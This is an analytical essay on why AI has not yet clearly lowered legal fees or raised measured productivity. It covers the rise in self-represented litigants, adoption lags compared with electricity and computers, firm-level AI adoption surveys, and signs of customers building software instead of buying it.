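A firm usually cuts its prices when its clients might otherwise leave. Clients find it hard to shop around for lawyers because, as Curl and colleagues explain, legal advice is a credence good, meaning buyers can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it. A client who wins a case may not know whether the lawyer was good or the other side's argument was weak. Many clients rely on prestige instead, and a low price can then look like a sign of poor quality.

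AI may also save hours that clients never paid for. According to LawSites, firms collect on average only 85.6% of the value of the work recorded by associates, the salaried lawyers below the rank of partner, and write off the rest. If an associate records 100 hours on a case, the firm gets paid for about 86. If AI removed the other 14, the firm would save money, but the client's bill would stay the same and outsiders would see no difference.

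The 8am data are consistent with this. Firms with 11 or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours than a year earlier but billed nearly 12% more of them. The share of recorded time they invoiced rose from 44% to 49%. Better record-keeping could also explain this, and Ambrogi does not attribute it to AI.

A law firm that charges a flat fee keeps everything it saves by using AI until a competitor undercuts it, so firms that expect large savings have a good reason to switch to flat fees.

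Few have done so. Flat fees fell from 16% of invoices in the first half of 2025 to 15% in the first half of 2026. The share of firms that bill only by the hour rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, although the share that charge only flat fees also rose, from 9.7% to 10.3%. Even in immigration law, where much of the work is routine, flat fees fell from 68.4% of invoices to 64%.

This is some evidence that AI has not yet brought small firms large and dependable savings. It isn't decisive, because a firm also has to predict how long a case will take before it can set a flat fee. Traffic firms charge flat fees on 87.7% of their invoices, and family lawyers on only 2.8%. Even if AI drafts the papers quickly, a divorce can drag on because a spouse refuses to negotiate.

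### Rules on who may sell legal advice

Curl and colleagues expected something like this. They distinguish legal outputs, such as contracts and court filings, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. They argue that AI will not make outcomes cheaper by default, because of professional rules, opponents who also use AI, and the need for people to judge cases and understand contracts. Their essay applies the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* to legal services.

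US states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and practising law generally includes applying legal knowledge to a particular person's situation. LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has fought lawsuits over these rules for years. In 2011 customers sued it in Missouri, and it agreed to compensate them and change how it did business. In 2015 it accepted conditions from North Carolina's state bar. Trademark lawyers in California sued it in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. LegalZoom has stayed in business, so the rules have probably raised the cost of automated legal help but not stopped it.

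The rules can also block free help. New York has a tick-box form for people sued by debt collectors, but one of the options is to invoke "laches", an argument that the other side waited too long. More than 70% of people in such cases lose because they never respond. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order.

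A more capable AI would not remove this obstacle, since even perfect advice could count as unlicensed practice. Some scholars argue that the rules don't apply because an AI is not a person, but the courts have not settled the question. A company selling an AI legal product therefore has to consider the risk that it is breaking the rules.

Seven states have changed their rules to create a new tier of legal service providers, somewhat like nurse practitioners in medicine, and ten more are considering it. Arizona also dropped its limits on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses operating under the new system grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah loosened its ownership rules but later tightened them, and its number fell from 39 to 11. If state rules are the main reason AI has not made routine legal work cheaper, prices for that work should now fall faster in Arizona than in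 Utah.

Ownership rules matter because many lawyers spend little of their time on law. In a 2017 study by Clio, which makes software for law firms, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administration and collecting payments. If every case needs a fixed amount of legal and non-legal work, AI that did all the legal work instantly would let a lawyer handle at most 40% more cases, because the other 5.7 hours would remain (8 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 1.4). AI that only halved the non-legal work would allow 55% more. Licensing rules don't prevent AI from doing tasks such as sending invoices, so better tools might reduce this work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that large companies with shared billing and marketing could sell legal help for $30 to $50 an hour, compared with the $260 that clients in the study paid.

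### More people are suing without a lawyer

The rules do little to stop people from asking a chatbot to help with their own lawsuits. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, people represented themselves in about 11% of cases. That share reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490.

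eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a newer count of 29,323 for 2026, as of May. If this is also for the fiscal year, which begins in October, it covers at most eight months, and the full year would bring at least 44,000.

The details are consistent with AI being the cause. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants, who don't. It was in types of cases where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The share barely moved in more specialised areas such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

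Shah and Levy also took a random sample of 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year, including complaints that lawyers wrote, and ran them through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes the conclusion. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, and attributes the increase to growing household debt and reduced federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. It adds that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when litigants had no chatbots to help them. If economic hardship alone can raise the share by four points, the recent rise of about six points seems less unusual.

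The debt explanation has a serious weakness. More lawsuits over unpaid debts would add defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,900. The retreat from enforcement may have contributed in 2025, but it came too late to explain the rise in fiscal 2024. Georgetown Law warns that AI detectors often flag human writing by mistake, but the detector used here flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't account for the recent numbers.

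AI probably caused much of the rise, but it is uncertain how much. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar increase in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it. The average number of these cases rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, so about 35% of the later cases were above the earlier average. After allowing for false alarms, the paper's measure of AI-style writing flagged only 13.9% of freely drafted complaints. That figure covers two large categories of cases, but if it holds more widely, the flagged complaints could explain at most two fifths of the increase. The rest may come from AI help that leaves no trace in the text, such as advice on where to file, or from other causes.

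Being able to file a lawsuit does not guarantee a remedy. People who represent themselves still win outright in fewer than 1% of cases that end within 180 days. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, though the flagged ones contained more legal citations. The flagged complaints also came more often from first-time plaintiffs, which could explain part of the difference. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as calling the effect on access to justice "sort of unclear".

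But the total number of people who got something from a lawsuit has probably risen. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed while the number of cases grew. As a result, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Settlement terms are usually private, so we don't know what these people received.

More people are representing themselves in court, as predicted, and this is the clearest market effect of AI in law. It would not show up in law firms' revenue, because these people don't pay a lawyer. State and local courts handle more than 90% of civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger there than in federal courts.

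### When both sides use AI

A client who hires a lawyer for a dispute mainly wants to do better than the other side. Curl and colleagues argue that if both sides become more productive, each may do more work to reach the same result.

Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, computers made searching easier. But there were many more documents to search, and each side could raise the other's costs by asking for too much or handing over too much. The 200 largest US companies reported that their average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on digitisation's role is limited.

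A textbook model of contests shows how cheaper work can leave the total cost unchanged. Two sides fight over a sum *V*. They buy amounts of legal work *x* and *y*, at a cost of *c* per unit, and the first side's chance of winning is *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). One more unit of work raises its expected winnings by

V × y ÷ (x + y)²

Each side keeps buying work until this gain equals the cost per unit, *c*. The two sides are alike, so *x* = *y*, and each buys *V* ÷ 4*c* units. At *c* per unit, each side spends *V* ÷ 4, whatever *c* is.

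If the dispute is over $100,000, each side spends $25,000, which buys 100 units of work at $250 per unit. If only one side has AI, and it cuts that side's cost to $25 per unit, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 91% and each side spends only about $8,300. So each side has a strong reason to adopt AI. Once both have it, each buys 1,000 units, but still spends $25,000 and still has an even chance of winning.

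The model assumes that more work always helps. If a court limits each side to 100 units, for example by restricting the length of filings, both sides' costs fall by 90%. Such a limit might remove the obstacle of adversarial spending, but better AI would not.

Court records provide some evidence of growing work per case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the filings, orders, hearings and other items in a court's log of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 38% more entries in their first 180 days than before AI, and cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more. The increase for lawyers is consistent with the argument of Curl and colleagues, but each side could be filing more just because drafting has become cheaper, rather than in response to the other. For self-represented litigants, the increase came almost entirely in simple kinds of cases, while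 contests between well-funded opponents are most likely in complex ones.

The arms race also doesn't affect work without an opponent, such as writing a will. If it were the main reason for high prices, we would expect prices to fall first in work with few disputes. Real estate law is a rough test, since many property sales involve no dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* (2026) shows that prices for this work were 7.7% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier. Something else must be keeping them up, perhaps weak competition or general inflation.

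### Judges and readers

If AI made all legal drafting free and instant, people would still have to decide the cases. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation by two to five times. Only Congress can add federal judges, and current guidance prohibits them from using AI to draft opinions. Arbel calculates that even if the US spent its entire civil legal aid budget on the federal courts, their capacity would grow by at most 30%.

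Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Since cases are not yet taking longer, a shortage of judges can't explain high legal prices in 2026. Courts may not keep up this pace, because the number of docket entries that self-represented cases generate per court had more than doubled by mid-2025.

Better AI could in principle remove this obstacle by deciding cases. The barriers to this are mainly legal and moral, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for human judges is a value judgement. Private arbitration could change sooner, because the two sides can choose who decides their dispute. A consumer fighting a small debt claim might prefer a quick decision by AI to years of waiting.

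The obstacle looks weaker for contracts. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, and Curl and colleagues expect a company's lawyers to need time to understand whatever AI drafts. But AI can also summarise a contract and point out unusual clauses. A person still has to decide which risks the company should accept, though that may take an hour instead of a week.

### Has cheaper work created more of it?

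Chang is more optimistic about lawyers and expects AI to expand legal work, as more efficient steam engines expanded Britain's use of coal. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal use had grown because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Cash machines are a well-known example of the same effect. The average US bank branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in cities.

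The argument requires demand to grow by more than enough to offset the labour saved. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers (20 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.54). The 43% increase alone would have left 7% fewer tellers, though Chang reports that total teller employment grew. Similarly, if AI halves the hours per case, the number of cases has to more than double before lawyers have more work than before. According to Chang's own sources on energy, increased use usually offsets only part of what efficiency saves, and a full Jevons effect may be rare.

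Lawyers at large firms worked more hours in 2026, but this is poor evidence for Chang's theory. In Jevons's account, people buy more because the price has fallen. Hourly rates rose at these firms, so the theory fits only if the hours per case fell enough to make whole cases cheaper, and we can't tell that from figures on rates and total hours. Self-represented plaintiffs are a better example, because their cost of drafting a complaint fell almost to nothing and they filed many more.

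Some clients also seem to be looking for cheaper help. Thomson Reuters (2025) found large companies moving work to firms with lower rates in the third quarter of 2025. This can lower a company's legal costs even if no firm cuts its rates. Companies can also use AI to do more of the work with their own lawyers. If they had done this on a large scale, outside firms should have lost hours, unless work from the boom in AI investment made up for the loss. Associates' hours are a good place to look, because these junior lawyers do much of the document review that AI should speed up. But Thomson Reuters found that their hours rose solidly in the second quarter of 2026.

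The prediction that lawyers would spend fewer hours per case remains unproven. AI may already have cut the time for many tasks, but a firm's total hours also depend on how many cases it takes and how much work it puts into each one. The broader claim that AI would "make legal services cheaper" was too vague to test, because it didn't specify a service, a buyer or a date. A better claim would be, for example, that the usual fee for an uncontested divorce in Arizona will fall by 30% after inflation by the end of 2028. Neither side could then cite unrelated prices, such as the hourly rate of a partner in New York, as evidence.

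## How long firms take to adopt a new technology and gain from it

Legal fees might be holding up only because law firms bought AI tools recently and still work much as they did before. People explain missing market effects in other trades the same way. This explanation concerns the fourth link, that enough firms adopt the tool and use it for enough of their work. A firm may wait years before buying a new technology, then need more years to gain much from it. Both delays have happened before, most famously with electricity.

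### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David compared computers with electricity in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. By his figures, only 3% of homes had electric light in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines (cited in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

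Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before they installed these motors. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows underneath. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

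At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could remove the shafts only when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

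David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that this let firms build light, single-storey factories, because walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Firms could also arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section without stopping the rest. Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Devine's figures show a similar change in output per hour, which rose 12% in the ten years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten.

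Owners had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric one would cost $80 a day to run plus $30 a day to pay for the building. The owner should keep the old factory until it wears out, because the new one would cost $110 a day in total. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from small ones. David also pointed out that architects and engineers needed training to design the new factories.

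The delay of roughly forty years therefore had two parts. Until 1900 hardly any factory machinery ran on electricity, so electricity could have little effect on the productivity statistics. By 1919 it supplied just over half of factory power, but productivity growth had not picked up because most owners had not redesigned their factories.

Electricity was not the only cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices within a decade, which gave owners a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois notes that TFP growth in the 1920s was spread across many sectors. He credits this growth more to America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods drive out old ones, than to electricity or the car.

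David and Wright also find widespread gains, with faster growth in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, but they take this as a sign that electricity contributed across manufacturing. The breadth of the gains can't settle whether electricity caused them, since a national willingness to let old firms fail would also affect every industry. Better evidence for electricity is that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

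### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere but in the productivity statistics, a mismatch that became known as the Solow paradox. US labour productivity had been growing by only about 1.5% a year since 1973. Growth roughly doubled to about 3% a year around 1995, then slowed again after about 2004.

Before the boom, David argued that firms needed time to reorganise around computers, as factory owners had needed time to reorganise around electric motors. The boom seemed to support him, but Pethokoukis also points to much faster chips and to inventions that did not exist or had not spread in 1987, including the web and online shopping. If those made the difference, firms would have gained much less from spending another decade reorganising around the computers of 1987, and the delay would have come partly from what computers could not yet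 do.

A simpler explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In the growth formula used for labour productivity, growth in any type of capital adds to output growth in proportion to that capital's share of income. If computers account for 1% of national income and firms increase their stock of computers by 20% a year, output grows by an extra 0.2 percentage points a year, which is too little to notice even if every computer is well worth its price.

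The economist Robert Gordon doubted that most firms had gained much even in the late 1990s. He attributed the acceleration in productivity growth largely to makers of computers and other durable goods, and to a temporary economic upswing. Productivity kept growing quickly after the 2001 recession, which counts against the upswing as an explanation.

If reorganisation caused the delay, firms could eventually gain a lot from the AI models they already have, but if missing inventions caused it, they will have to wait for better models.

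### Spending that the statistics don't count

Productivity figures can also fall while firms are preparing for a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why. A general-purpose technology requires firms to train people, redesign procedures and develop new products. Official statistics count the hours people spend on this work but mostly exclude the value it creates from output, so measured productivity falls at first. It rises later, when firms benefit from the new procedures, forming a J shape on a graph.

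A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes 100 units of a product a year. For two years, ten of them stop making the product to redesign the firm's work around AI. After that, all 100 workers make 110 units each a year. The last column of the table counts the redesign as output, valued at the units those ten workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including the redesign |
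|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 11,000 | 110 | 110 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 10%, although nobody works any worse. In the third year, it rises by 22%, more than twice the real improvement. Part of the real improvement of 1,000 units a year is a return on the 2,000 units the firm gave up. If a normal return on that investment is 400 units a year, only the other 600 are a gain in total factor productivity, but the official figures would include all 1,000.

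The same reasoning shows how much the J-curve could hide in a whole economy. If a share *s* of all output is uncounted investment, then

measured output = true output × (1 − s)

Measured growth is too low only while *s* is rising. If it goes from 0 to 2% over four years, the statistics understate growth by about half a percentage point a year. But 2% of all work equals 48 minutes a week for every full-time worker in the country, so anyone who says a J-curve is hiding large gains from AI should be able to find people spending that time. A survey could ask employees how many hours they spend learning to use AI and redesigning their work around it.

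Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no such survey, so they estimated hidden investment from share prices. If buying $1 million of computers tends to go with a $3 million rise in a firm's market value, they infer that the firm also invested about $2 million in training and reorganisation. By this method, true TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures understated TFP growth between those dates by about 0.3 percentage points a year, mostly because of software. If investors overpay for technology shares, or value a company more highly because it has few competitors, the method wrongly counts the extra market value as hidden investment.

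The estimates are also weak evidence about language models, since the data end in 2017. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) cites a 2025 Census Bureau paper on older forms of AI as confirming a J-curve among early users of AI in industry.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. At about the same time, the US Census Bureau found in its survey that 18% of American firms did.

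Part of the gap comes from the definition of AI. Yotzov and colleagues included older kinds of machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, which is what people usually mean when they talk about AI automating office work. The Census Bureau also surveys many tiny businesses, and the person who fills in the form is usually not an executive, so they may not know about all the AI the firm uses.

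The wording of survey questions also affects how much AI use firms report. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new question covers any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) states that reported use rose from about 10% to about 18% when the question changed.

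Spending records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and software, tracks the share of its business customers that pay for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts that share at 46.6% in January 2026. By September it was more than half, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which appears to use Ramp's data. Ramp's customers may be keener on technology than the average firm. Spending records also miss businesses whose staff use only free chatbots, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

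The latest Census figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the survey.

| What the figure counts, for US firms | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
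| The same | September to October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Paid for an AI product | January 2026 | 46.6% |
| The same | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Uses any of several AI technologies, according to an executive | November 2025 | 78% |

Growth within one survey series is more reliable than the gap between two series. On the broader Census question, AI use rose by 7.3 percentage points in 11 months. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. Averaged over the six latest surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

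Firms have mostly adopted AI at about the rate they predicted. At the start of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June matched this. In the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months, and 24.6% were using it by early October. This suggests that few firms are trying to adopt AI and failing. Most firms that did not use AI had no plans to start soon.

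### How much they use it

A firm counts as an AI user even if one person used a chatbot once to draft an email. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours per working week.

| Executive's use of AI in a typical week | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

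American employees reported slightly more, about 1.8 hours. By the summer of 2026, the average for executives had risen to 2.1 hours. About 2% of firms account for more than half of the spending. Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, even though adoption is growing quickly.

At this level of use, even an excellent tool has little effect. Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week uses it for less than 4% of their working time. AI saves them 1.5 hours if it makes that work twice as fast, and 18 minutes if it makes it 20% faster. In late 2025, AI use looked more like the use of electricity in 1900, when electric motors drove under 5% of factory machinery, than in 1919.

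The comparison has limits. Hours of use are a poor measure for agents, because a programmer can spend five minutes instructing an agent that then works for three hours. Light users may also have found nothing else that the tool does well enough. An executive who finds a chatbot useful for an hour a week can use it for ten hours at almost no extra cost, whereas a factory owner in 1900 could not run a whole mill on electricity without rebuilding it.

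Given such light use, it is unsurprising that 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average gain in productivity, measured as sales per employee, was 0.29%. If all of that gain came from the 11% of firms that reported an effect, their average gain was about 2.6%.

These answers are rough because executives could choose only "no impact", a small effect of less than 5% or a large one of more than 5%. The researchers then counted small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%. An executive would hardly notice that sales per employee were 1% higher than they would have been without AI, so some of the firms reporting no impact may have had a small one. The three years also began before most of today's tools existed.

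Executives expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% across the four countries and about 2.3% in the United States, or roughly 0.5% and 0.8% a year. Their one-year forecasts of their own sales and staffing have been fairly accurate, but forecasting the effect of a new technology over three years is much harder. Employees in the United States expected a smaller gain of 0.9%.

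Even so, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity. If their firms already had a powerful technology and only needed a few years to reorganise around it, more of them would presumably expect a gain. Either they underestimate AI or they don't believe it can do much for their business.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for long lags in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing a new AI method, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A better model speeds up the first two stages much more than the third, which they expect to take decades, as it did with electricity.

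A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to test the system on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade doctors to rely on the results. If the supplier releases a better model, the hospital may have to repeat some of the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because people there have good reasons to demand evidence first, and some of that evidence takes a fixed time to collect. For example, it takes five years to measure five-year survival after a treatment, however capable the model is.

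In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor keep to this view, but they also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their position therefore rests on limits in what AI can do as well as on slow institutions. Patel's reply to the lag defence is that firms would take on truly human-like AI as readily as they hire people, but Narayanan and Kapoor, like Patel, don't think such AI exists.

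### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

AI needs new data centres, but AI and cloud companies are building those, and the customer needs only a computer and an internet connection. A subscription costs little compared with a factory, so a firm has less reason than the old factory owners had to wait until its equipment wears out. The firm still has to reorganise, which took factory owners time as well as money.

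New firms can avoid much of the delay in adopting AI because they have no old procedures to replace and can hire people who already work with it. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) therefore expect the effects of AI to appear in start-ups before they appear in established firms. They ranked American industries by how often people ask Claude to do the kinds of tasks those industries involve. After ChatGPT's release, the higher-ranked industries had 20% more new firms than the others, and the new firms started with about 25% fewer employees.

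The difference was already statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out. That is surprisingly early if better tools caused it, though founders may have been betting on what AI would soon do. Layoffs at technology companies could also explain the increase, because people who lose their jobs sometimes start businesses. But Bena and colleagues found that founders tended to come from companies that were still hiring, which makes it less likely that layoffs explain the whole increase.

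AI might also speed up its own adoption. It can write the code that connects a model to a firm's old databases, turn recorded meetings into written procedures and teach employees to use the new system. Electric motors could not help factory owners design buildings suited to them. But AI helps least with the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, such as waiting for a regulator's approval or for colleagues to trust a new system.

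Stephen Messer, who founded an AI company and has an interest in the answer, predicts a lag of five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the gains should appear in productivity data between late 2027 and late 2030. Messer reports that improvements take weeks instead of years at companies in his firm's network, but these companies chose to work with an AI supplier.

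New apps boomed within about a year of good coding agents appearing, which shows how short the lag can be when developers don't need anyone else to agree. The lag for an insurance company, at the other extreme, is probably longer than a year, but there is no reason to assume it will be forty years.

### How to tell a lag from a missing ability

A firm that gains nothing from AI may be slow to reorganise, or it may be using a tool that can't do the work. Total productivity would stay flat in either case, so we can't use it to distinguish the two explanations. But they differ on when gains should appear and which firms should get them.

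| What to observe | If firms are slow to reorganise | If the AI lacks an ability |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that keeps using the same model for two years | Its gains keep growing. | Its gains level off within months. |
| The release of a much better model | Little changes at first. | Gains rise at many firms at about the same time. |
| New firms built around AI | They produce far more per worker than older rivals and take their customers. | They do little better than older rivals with the same tools. |

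Some evidence from programming suggests that the limited ability of earlier models was holding programmers back. The gains of the earliest Claude Code users had levelled off until Anthropic released a better model, and people in METR's pilot worked much faster with a newer model without reorganising anything.

Programmers can switch to a new model in minutes, but banks and hospitals may take longer. Their gains may be delayed because reorganising takes time or because the models aren't good enough yet. These causes can overlap, since a firm may reorganise only when a model is good enough to justify the trouble. A fairer test for slower industries would compare two similar banks that started using the same model two years apart. If the earlier bank is well ahead, and the later one catches up over the next two years without a better model, then reorganising takes time and pays off. If both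 improve only when they switch to a better model, the delay came from the limits of the earlier model.

Comparing new and old firms is easier, because it doesn't require persuading a bank to keep an old model. New firms in industries exposed to AI start with fewer employees, but they may also sell less, so this finding alone doesn't show that they are more productive. It would be useful to compare sales per employee at three-year-old firms with that at older firms in the same industry and at three-year-old firms from before ChatGPT.

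## Software purchases, share prices and interest rates

Customers can stop buying a product as soon as they have something better, and investors can sell a company's shares as soon as they expect that to happen. Purchases, share prices and interest rates could therefore move while most firms are still reorganising, years before AI has any clear effect on national productivity.

### Are customers building software instead of buying it?

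If AI makes programming cheap, a company that rents project-tracking software could ask its own staff to build a replacement. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looks for signs of this. It sets out five links between better AI and fewer software purchases, and lists the evidence that would count against each. The last column of the table gives some of the findings.

| Link | What would count against it | Evidence up to October 2026 |
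|---|---|---|
| AI agents get better at software tasks. | Progress slows. | The length of task that agents complete half the time, measured in human working time, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. |
| People build more software. | Growth stays on its earlier trend. | Uploads of code to GitHub rose 80% in a year, compared with an earlier average of 15%. |
| More of it competes with paid products. | Such projects stay the same share of all new ones. | Projects calling themselves an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 to 11.9 per 100,000. |
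| People use the alternatives. | Use stays negligible. | One free rival to the note-taking program Notion has 2.4% as many installations. A free rival to Postman, a programmers' tool, has 54% as many. |
| Buyers switch from buying to building. | Spending shares and installations stay the same. | Purchased software gained share, but some buyers report skipping purchases. |

The evidence for a change gets weaker towards the end of the chain. In the US national accounts, the share of software investment that went to ready-made software rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. The share for software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%, and the rest, for software that outside firms wrote to order, fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

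These figures have two weaknesses. They end in 2025, when good coding agents were still new and many customers were still under contract. Statisticians also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If an agent lets a developer finish a program in one week instead of ten, recorded investment in that program falls by 90%, so a boom in in-house software could go unrecorded. A large drop in software purchases would be easier to detect, and there was none by 2025.

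Surveys give newer evidence. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. The money involved may still be small. If 32% of firms each skipped one purchase in 200, and all purchases were the same size, total spending would fall by only 0.16%. In a separate survey of developers, 18.6% of those who build software for their own organisation said they were replacing a paid supplier, while far more were writing small scripts.

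Cheaper programming alone may not be enough to make customers build their own software instead of buying it. Suppose a subscription costs $40,000 over three years, while building a replacement by hand would cost $80,000 for the programming and $30,000 for testing, hosting and repairs. If AI cuts the programming cost by nine tenths, the total cost of building falls from $110,000 to $38,000. That is $2,000 less than the subscription, a saving that one serious failure could use up.

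The Craft suite, a set of 12 free programs modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel, is an extreme example of fast software development. Its developers and their AI agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days in the autumn of 2026, but according to the project's own plans, the typical program is only 50% ready for real work.

Being able to build software in-house can help even a customer that never does so, because a supplier may cut its price to keep the contract. Malo and colleagues therefore expect suppliers that face this threat to come under pressure on prices or revenue by 2031. As an earlier sign, they would look for more than 18.6% of in-house developers to be replacing paid suppliers by 2028. If AI keeps improving and these measures stay flat, they accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong.

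Buyers of freelance work have already cut back. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. Its managers partly blamed AI. Its competitor Upwork lost only 4.1% of its active clients and reported more AI-related work. Both companies sell many services besides programming, so we can't tell from these figures how many customers replaced a freelance programmer with an AI agent.

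### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a free website where programmers answer each other's questions, and chatbots now answer such questions instantly. Programmers posted 986 new questions on the site in September 2026, down 99.1% from 112,934 a month in 2022, according to Malo and colleagues.

The decline began long before ChatGPT. The number of questions peaked at about 207,000 a month in March 2014 and fell by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022. If it had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 78,000 a month in 2026, so the earlier trend accounts for less than a third of the drop since 2022. Malo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that activity fell after ChatGPT's release relative to comparable forums.

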